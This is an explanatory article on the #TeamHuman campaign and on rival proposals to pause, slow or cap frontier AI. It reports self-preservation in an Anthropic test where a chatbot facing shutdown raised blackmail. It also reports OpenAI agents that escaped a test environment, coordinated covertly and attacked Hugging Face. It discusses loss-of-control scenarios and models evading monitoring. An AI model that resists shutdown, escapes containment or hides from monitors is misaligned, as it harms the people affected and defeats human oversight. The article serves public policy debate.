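# The #TeamHuman movement and the proposal for international agreements to slow frontier AI development

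## The Team Human campaign and the technology it wants to slow

Team Human (styled #TeamHuman) is a public campaign urging governments to slow development of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through international agreements. Online video creators represent it publicly, and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, collects signatures for it. The campaign is separate from media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's podcast and 2019 book, *Team Human*.

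The Team Human campaign began in early October 2026. On 8 October the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced that it had launched three initiatives within a week to mobilise creators, the music industry and others. On 13 October *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced Team Human to readers of the Center's newsletter as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Dan Hendrycks is the Center's executive director.

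People who join sign a two-sentence statement declaring that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it. Citing "a chorus of experts", they call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The statement doesn't specify a rate, a starting date or which systems it covers, so someone who wants a modest licensing scheme and someone who wants all work on advanced models to stop could both honestly sign it.

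### Signing, and where the signatures go

People sign on the campaign's main page, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, by entering their name, email address, country and postal code. The organisers use the postal code to send the signature to the signer's district representative. The Center also promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels "this fall". After signing, people get a link to further things they can do, and creators get a separate invitation. The organisers' theory is that governments will not act until they see how much the public cares.

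The country menu runs from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe and includes China and Russia, so people almost anywhere can sign. The organisers say that the United States, China and other major nations must slow down together, but they have announced no plan to deliver the signatures to Beijing. Any pressure from the signatures will therefore fall on American and European politicians, who would then have to persuade China to join through diplomacy.

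Two months after the campaign's launch, the number of people who have signed is unknown, and so is whether the Center has made its delivery. The Center's AI Safety Newsletter introduced the campaign on 13 October, and its archive lists three later editions, the last dated 24 November. Their headlines and subtitles concern cyberattacks, the US midterm elections, a dispute over strategy among safety advocates, and the stock market flotation of the AI company Anthropic, and none of them mentions Team Human. This is weak evidence either way, since the Center could easily have made the delivery without putting it in a headline.

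### The Center for AI Safety

Besides its advocacy, the Center for AI Safety does research, builds up the field of AI safety and runs a computing cluster. Team Human reuses a format the Center tried in 2023, when it published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* and invited prominent people to sign. The signers agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, head the list. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed. Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

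The Center explained at the time that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge by letting each worried expert see how many others shared the concern. A one-sentence statement that proposed no policy suited that purpose and was easy for chief executives to sign. Team Human asks for a specific government action, which is harder to endorse, and addresses the general public rather than experts and executives. The campaign's page includes human extinction in its list of dangers and links to the 2023 statement there.

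During 2026 the Center's public work became more confrontational. On 16 September its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, signed a letter to US Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers, who included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits of advanced models, and a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. They did not ask for a slowdown. Team Human, which calls for a global slowdown, followed about three weeks later.

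In November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accused the firm of trading on a reputation for safety while recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, wrote that the Center had led the joint statement behind this charge and that more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Nobel laureates. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had been one of the first names on the Center's list in 2023.

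### Why creators

Public attention to AI risk had jumped a few weeks before the launch. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post had 159 million views and that a fringe worry had become a general topic of conversation. The heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits their calls with increasing attention further.

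The companies, however, are awkward advocates for their own restraint. Newton pointed out that critics can reasonably suspect them of marketing, shifting blame, or regulatory capture (seeking rules that suit themselves). Their employees had asked for government help in July, arguing, as Fortune (2026) reported, that a firm that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals. The argument is sensible, but the people making it have a stake in the outcome. Science presenters and gaming channels have no model to sell, and they reach viewers who wouldn't read a policy paper.

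The signatory with the most YouTube subscribers is Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science and engineering videos, with 83.1 million. Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes animated science films, has 25.6 million. Rebecca Zamolo (23.3 million) makes family entertainment, Preston (17.9 million) makes gaming videos, and The Infographics Show (15.5 million) makes animated explainers. Smaller channels on the list cover fitness, music and earth science.

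The organisers add these audiences together and advertise creators with "300M+ subscribers". Twenty-one of the channels on the campaign's page total about 276 million, and Rober alone accounts for 30 per cent of that. The total counts subscriptions, so a viewer who follows Rober, Kurzgesagt and MinuteEarth is counted three times. The number of separate accounts subscribed to the 21 channels is therefore between 83.1 million, if every other channel's subscribers also follow Rober, and about 276 million, if no audiences overlap. The published figures cannot narrow that range.

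Subscribers also aren't necessarily supporters of the campaign. They subscribed for free, often years ago, to watch videos of squirrel obstacle courses or Minecraft, and many are probably too young to vote. The creators can put a message in front of a very large audience, and the signature count would be the natural way to find out how many viewers act on it.

### The reasons signers give

The creators' fears vary. Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and also worries about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation made with AI. The organisers' list on Team Human is longer and covers scams, faked videos of real people, artists forced to compete with imitations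 of themselves, children raised on recommendation algorithms, surveillance, engineered pandemics and "killer robots".

Some of these reasons support a slowdown better than others. People already produce misinformation and imitate artists with models that anyone can use, and those models would remain available if frontier development slowed. A slowdown might, however, keep the next generation of fakes from becoming more convincing. The environmental case depends on how governments slow development. A cap on computing power would limit data centre construction and electricity demand, whereas a rule requiring tests before release might save no energy. The worry that Joseph's Machines describes fits the proposal most closely, because it concerns what more powerful systems might do, and those systems do not exist yet.

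Keeping the list broad has a practical advantage. Before Team Human began, researchers at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety, had found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. A campaign about extinction alone would have appealed to fewer people. But legislators can learn from a signature only that the signer wants AI to slow down. They cannot tell which harm the signer had in mind, and so which slowdown would satisfy them.

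### How safety groups recruit and pay creators

Team Human grew out of earlier efforts to support people who make videos about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published before the campaign, describes several organisations that train, fund or sponsor these people. For about a decade, wealthy donors had paid for research and policy work aimed at elite institutions. Some in the movement then decided it had plenty of findings but too few people who could explain them.

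One result, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of what they published in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects through a digital media scheme, whose application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group, pays established channels directly. The videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million.

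Those figures explain why safety groups go to creators, though a view shows only that someone started watching. The figures are also little guide to what the presenter believes. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", while taking the opposing views seriously. The search for an audience can also lead creators to present research through its most frightening detail. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has a little over 300,000 subscribers, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot, faced with being switched off, raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on another detail in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

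Opponents have criticised the movement's funding. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Sacks is not neutral, since he has launched his own political fund. OpenAI, Meta and allies of President Trump have also paid for political groups that attack the safety movement. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, says spending by both camps has polarised the field and drawn policymakers away from AI's effects on civil rights. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, worries that too many safety advocates are friendly with the companies and avoid proposals that would seriously hurt them. An international agreement to slow AI development could hurt the companies that much.

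It is not known whether anyone paid the creators who signed Team Human. Payments to creators elsewhere in the movement make the question fair, but they are not evidence of payment here. Unlike making a sponsored film, signing a petition requires no production budget, and a creator can add a name and a sentence of explanation in a few minutes.

The statement's "chorus of experts" also needs some qualification. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, though the article cited no survey for this. The Center's 2023 list shows that many eminent scientists take the risk seriously, but it can't show that most do, because only people who agree with a petition sign it. Both claims could be true, since an expert may think extinction is far from imminent and still want governments to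 treat the risk as a priority.

### What a frontier model is and how companies build one

The campaign targets frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model that led the field two years ago is ordinary now, so a rule about "the frontier" needs criteria for identifying it.

The core of such a system is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random parameter values and feed the network text split into short pieces called tokens. The network predicts the next token, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this across trillions of tokens produces a model that has learned grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning. Developers then train the model further on tasks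 with graded results, such as solving a mathematical problem or repairing a program, and reinforce the approaches that worked. Because the model acquires its abilities through training instead of having them written in by hand, nobody can reliably identify them by examining its parameters. This is what the organisers mean when they say that companies do not fully understand what they are building.

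Training compute is the total number of calculations in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. For the main phase of training a language model, engineers use a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

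Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). An AI chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second might sustain 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 475 years, while 10,000 working together could finish in 17 days. The largest training runs use far more compute than this example, so frontier development takes place in huge data centres that a few firms own or rent.

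AI chips are processors specialised for doing this kind of arithmetic in massive parallel. They are expensive physical objects that few companies can design and fewer can manufacture. This makes them much easier for an inspector to count than ideas, which is why Team Human wants governments to track and guard them. But compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Better training methods and data let a developer reach the same ability with fewer calculations, and the graded practice that follows the main phase can add a lot of skill that the simple formula leaves out. Companies also need chips to run finished models for users, so the same building can be used for training one month and for running models the next.

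The American companies that build frontier models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The strongest developers elsewhere are Chinese, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they publish the parameters of many of their models for anyone to download. On 29 September 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported, the five American companies and Nvidia, which mainly designs AI chips, signed a set of voluntary safety commitments called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The title can mislead, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In most of the debate over a slowdown, superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which does not yet exist.

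### Automated AI research and loss of control

Arguments for urgency rest mainly on two ideas. One is automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and improve AI systems. A human researcher who wants a better model proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs an experiment on a smaller model, studies the result and decides what to try next. An agent, a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps on its own, can do parts of that cycle. If agents could do all of it, a company could run thousands of copies at once, day and night, and each improved model would be a better researcher for the next round. Writers on the subject call this recursive self-improvement, and the Center accuses Anthropic of racing towards it.

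People disagree about how much the loop would speed up AI development. More researchers produce more ideas, but testing each idea takes chips. If experiments are the scarce resource, a thousand agents would spend much of their time waiting to run them. If the scarce resource is good judgement about which experiments to run, automation could bring very fast progress on the chips that companies already own, and a limit on new chips would do much less to restrain development.

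The other idea is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. This could happen suddenly, if a system copied itself to computers beyond its developer's reach and resisted attempts to stop it. It could also happen gradually, if governments and businesses handed over so many decisions that nobody could switch the systems off without unbearable disruption. Neither version requires a system that hates people. Whatever goal a system is assigned, it has a reason to avoid shutdown if being shut down would mean failing at that goal.

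"Loss of control" also describes much smaller events. In their letter to the Senate, the signers ARI brought together wrote of "loss-of-control incidents" with unreleased models. The July break-in is the obvious example. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. But according to Fortune, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests. OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time, and people regained it. The campaign most fears a case in which recovery is impossible. Recoverable incidents are evidence that containment fails and that agents will exploit the failure, which makes the worse case easier to imagine but does not show how likely it is.

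### How fast the frontier is moving

A demand to slow something down presupposes some idea of its speed. Individual benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers set for AI models, are poor speedometers, because a test that is hard one year is often too easy the next. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in the field, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Its statisticians assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and they fit both to the published results with a curve of this form:

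expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the parameter a sets how steeply scores on a given benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about half. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the easy benchmarks of the past and the hard ones of the present can be placed on the same scale. The units have no meaning outside the index, so a difference in points is easiest to read as an amount of time.

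On this scale, a slowdown would appear as a smaller yearly rise in the best score. A single new record is weak evidence of whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because companies release models at irregular intervals and a jump may follow months without one.

The index measures performance on tests, which are more clearly defined than jobs. A model's score can rise without a matching improvement at work that has vague goals and hard-to-grade results.

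## Slowdown, pause, speed limit and ban

A slowdown, a pause, a speed limit and a ban are different policies, though people who want to restrain frontier AI often use the words interchangeably. A slowdown is any measure that makes frontier AI advance more slowly than it otherwise would, without necessarily stopping it. A pause stops a defined kind of development for a set time or until a condition is met. A speed limit caps how fast developers may advance, for example by imposing a minimum wait between one model and the next. A conditional ban prohibits building a kind of system, usually superintelligence, until stated conditions are met.

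These policies can delay superintelligence by very different amounts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the best model scores 100 on a scale of capability, the score rises by 12 points a year, and superintelligence begins at 150. With no restrictions, developers reach superintelligence in four years and two months. A six-month pause delays them until four years and eight months, and a speed limit of 6 points a year delays them until eight years and four months. A conditional ban on superintelligence changes nothing for the first four years, then holds developers just below 150 for as long as the conditions remain unmet. The pause may cause a delay of less than six months, because companies can keep collecting chips and ideas during it and make up some of the lost time afterwards.

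Each of these proposals can be defined by what it restricts, how long the restriction lasts, what lifts it and who decides.

### Two demands on one page

Team Human's organisers write on the campaign's page, "We demand one thing: slow down AI." In the next sentence they add a second demand, joining a call for a conditional ban on smarter-than-human AI that would last until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public agrees to go ahead.

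The slowdown would cover all new frontier models, with governments restricting how and when companies build them. The organisers give no duration, but they say the purpose is to work out how people can stay in control, so the slowdown would presumably end once that was done. The United States, China and other major nations would decide, and an international watchdog would check on them. The ban would cover only systems smarter than people. It has two explicit conditions, and scientists and the public would judge whether they had been met.

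A government could adopt either policy without the other. If it allowed each company one new model a year, with no limit on ability, it would slow AI down but might still end up licensing a superintelligence that most scientists thought unsafe. If it banned only superintelligence, companies could continue at full speed for now. The two policies complement each other, since a slowdown would give scientists more time to find out whether the ban's conditions could be met. But the wording doesn't make this relationship clear, so a legislator who receives the signatures has to work it out. The organisers also promise to "enforce a speed limit" without saying what the limit would be, and cite a poll about a pause.

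### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

The best-known pause proposal is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily. They were less specific about what should happen after the pause. They wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, but did not make finishing those rules a condition for resuming. None of the leading companies announced a pause.

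OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever went further that year, writing that preventing the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the cost of building it was falling and the number of developers was rising. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a conditional ban. Nobody could develop superintelligence until scientists had reached a broad consensus that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backed going ahead. Team Human joins this call, which had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The statement doesn't specify who would certify the consensus, or whether public support means a poll, a referendum or a vote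 in parliament. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, is one attempt to turn such a ban into international law.

In 2026, a broad coalition published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes the same prohibition in a longer list of principles. Another principle is that developers should not design systems that can improve themselves autonomously. That rule would apply much sooner than a ban on superintelligence, because a system could begin to improve itself while it is still much worse than the best humans at most tasks.

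### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signers include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

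In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down, but wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Manton Reece, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the request, likewise read it as preparation for future coordination in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

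The letter is a request to make a slowdown possible, so it would not itself restrict AI development. People who wanted an immediate slowdown could sign it, and so could people who thought one might become necessary later but hoped it never would. The letter also concerns only AI systems that do AI research, while Team Human's slowdown would cover frontier AI as a whole. Team Human's organisers cite the letter accurately, but a hurried reader could easily think that 1,300 insiders had asked for a slowdown.

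According to Fortune, the signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", so they wanted such tools in place before deciding whether to use them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among developers that progress might soon have to slow.

### The company leaders' calls of September 2026

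Six weeks later, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He added that "progress will still seem fast", so he evidently meant a modest reduction. Within two days, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, had backed the call.

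Amodei still considered the 2023 letter premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) reports his view that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and that studying their alignment risks was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Since then, AI systems had begun to help build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

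The September calls propose slowing the growth of AI capability but don't specify by how much. Amodei would decide how long the slowdown should last by whether risk prevention is keeping up, but nobody had yet proposed a way to measure that. He has also complained that political institutions are too slow. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If the problem is the gap between the speed of AI development and the speed of politics, faster legislation would also narrow it.

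### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Amodei filled in many of the details on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out principles for legislation covering all frontier developers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-level access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The government would have the power to block risky training.

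Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The embedded evaluators address this weakness, because an outsider with an employee's access could see what a company had left out.

The speed limit is the most specific part. A company that finishes a model much stronger than its last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting that model help build the next one. This would slow a company a little at today's speeds and a great deal in the runaway case that Amodei wants to prevent. If a generation takes 12 months, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to about 15 months and slows the company by a fifth. If automated research cuts the cycle to one month, the same wait stretches it to four, so the company completes three generations a year instead of twelve. However fast the research becomes,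 a 90-day wait allows at most about four much stronger generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

The calculation assumes that nobody works on the next model during the wait. In practice, staff and older models could keep working on it, so the delay would be shorter. The wait also doesn't limit how large an improvement each new model can be. If regulators set the threshold for "much stronger" too high, a company could release a series of small improvements without ever triggering the wait.

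Amodei does not regard any of this as a pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The wait resembles a short pause, but it applies to one use of one model while the rest of the company keeps working.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, approved of the direction of Amodei's plan but thought it far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement, which Amodei rarely mentions. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon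 as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and governments to then negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Domestic waits and inspections might provide enough time if a year or two of extra care is sufficient, but not if the work takes a decade. Lifland judges that nobody is that close to knowing how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence, while Amodei believes that safe development is possible. Neither can prove his view. The plan also had little support on the other side. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

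### OpenAI's limit relative to people

On the day Amodei's plan appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal would set a ceiling on capability that developers could raise in stages, whereas Amodei's would regulate the time between steps.

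According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the ceiling could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

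In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair as the proposal stands, because it sets no specific limit. It could become a real limit if an independent body had to approve each increase and could refuse. Even so, the two men have moved a long way from their 2023 position. In OpenAI's post, they now write that they would rather go without superintelligence than have people lose control of the future to it. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and says the pause hurt its competitive position.

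### Measuring the limit with perplexity

OpenAI suggests defining a ceiling in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, the quality of a model's predictions is some indication of the intelligence available to harness.

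To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text it has not seen and notes the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Its log-perplexity, which engineers also call the loss, is about 1.39. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a perplexity of about 2.4 and a log-perplexity of about 0.87. Lower values are better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum value.

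overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent. That doesn't sound like the distance between a chatty assistant and a research mathematician, which makes it hard to decide where a limit belongs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities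 would appear at which points on this scale.

Pachocki suggests that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to the Chinese technology reporter Yang Liang (杨, in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据*), one milestone that would let them proceed is a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

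A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute: it would cover progress from better algorithms, which lower perplexity without using more compute. Much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from getting more out of each calculation, as a researcher at the evaluation group METR pointed out in Mowshowitz's post.

Comparing companies is harder because the score depends on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens. In the example above, the first model gave the whole text a probability of 1/256. If another developer's software had split the same text into two long tokens instead of four short ones, the same prediction would have a perplexity of 16 instead of 4. Companies would need a common test text and a common unit, such as loss per character, before they could share a limit. According to Yang, Pachocki concedes that different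 test data make direct comparison difficult. He also concedes that nobody knows the lowest perplexity that the inherent unpredictability of text allows, and that near this minimum a tiny fall in perplexity might bring a huge jump in ability.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

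Loss measures only pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later practice on tasks with graded results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower on capability, 137 against 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

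Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training in ways that worsen the reported loss without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. The last objection is that if only pretraining counts, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic trains models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

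OpenAI's data support the objection that perplexity misses some progress. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built nearly everything OpenAI released up to late 2025, including the models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may track progress better now, but companies could go back to improving models by other means whenever a perplexity limit constrained them.

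Kaplan suggests tracking three more things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan's list is a partial answer, since each item still needs an agreed test. The list would also help with Amodei's plan, which requires a way to tell when a model is much stronger than the last.

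### What a developer could do next

A hypothetical company has just finished a model, A, that is far stronger than its predecessor and can double the speed of the company's own research. The company wants to use A immediately to develop a successor, B, which it expects to be much more capable than A but still short of superintelligence. In the table, each proposal is in force and everyone obeys it.

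| Proposal | What it restricts | What lifts it, and who decides | What the company may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass; companies, or governments if companies refuse | Use A to plan B, but wait six months to train B |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support; nobody named to judge them | Use A and train B immediately |
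| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Superintelligence, and systems designed to improve themselves autonomously | For superintelligence, the same two conditions | Use A as an assistant, but not hand it the whole research process |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Governments would first develop the tools | Use A and train B immediately |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate of capability gains | Risk prevention keeps up; nobody named to judge it | Continue, but more slowly, by an unstated amount |
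| Amodei, November 2026 | A much stronger model's work on its successor, and risky training | 60 to 90 days pass; government may block training | Keep A away from B for 60 to 90 days, while staff and older models continue |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Models beyond an agreed limit | Proof of sufficient safeguards; no checker named | Use A immediately, but stop if B would cross the limit |
| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development | An international deal, or the failure of talks | Stop work on B |
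| Team Human, October 2026 | Frontier AI in general, and smarter-than-human AI | Governments set the pace; scientists and the public lift the ban | Continue at whatever pace governments allow |

Amodei's November plan and OpenAI's proposal would treat this company in nearly opposite ways. Amodei would restrict what it does with A, a model that already exists, and might let it build B after three months with no fixed ceiling on B's ability. OpenAI's proposal would let the company use A as soon as A finished training, and would limit the company only by how B scored. If most of B's improvement came from reinforcement learning, B's perplexity might hardly change, and a limit based on perplexity alone would never stop the company.

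Automated research would also leave less time to enforce a ban on superintelligence. On the invented scale from the start of the section, a developer moving at 12 points a year needs ten months to get from 140 to the forbidden 150. At four times that speed, it needs about ten weeks. In that time, someone has to notice that the line is near and stop the work, using tests that may not have been designed for such a system. A ban would be much safer if a speed limit slowed developers before they reached the line, and this is the best reason for Team Human to ask for both.

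### Whether short statements hide disagreement

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, has criticised short statements of this kind for hiding disagreement. People who want incompatible things can sign the same sentence, and a long list of signatures then suggests a consensus on policy that doesn't exist. In the table, for example, Amodei and Lifland both want frontier AI to advance more slowly, and either could sign Team Human's first sentence, that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it. But Lifland's first step is the pause that Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable.

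Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, have replied that such statements create common knowledge, which was also the Center for AI Safety's stated aim in 2023. The text has to be short for this purpose, because every added detail gives somebody a reason not to sign. Details can come later, once people feel able to discuss the subject.

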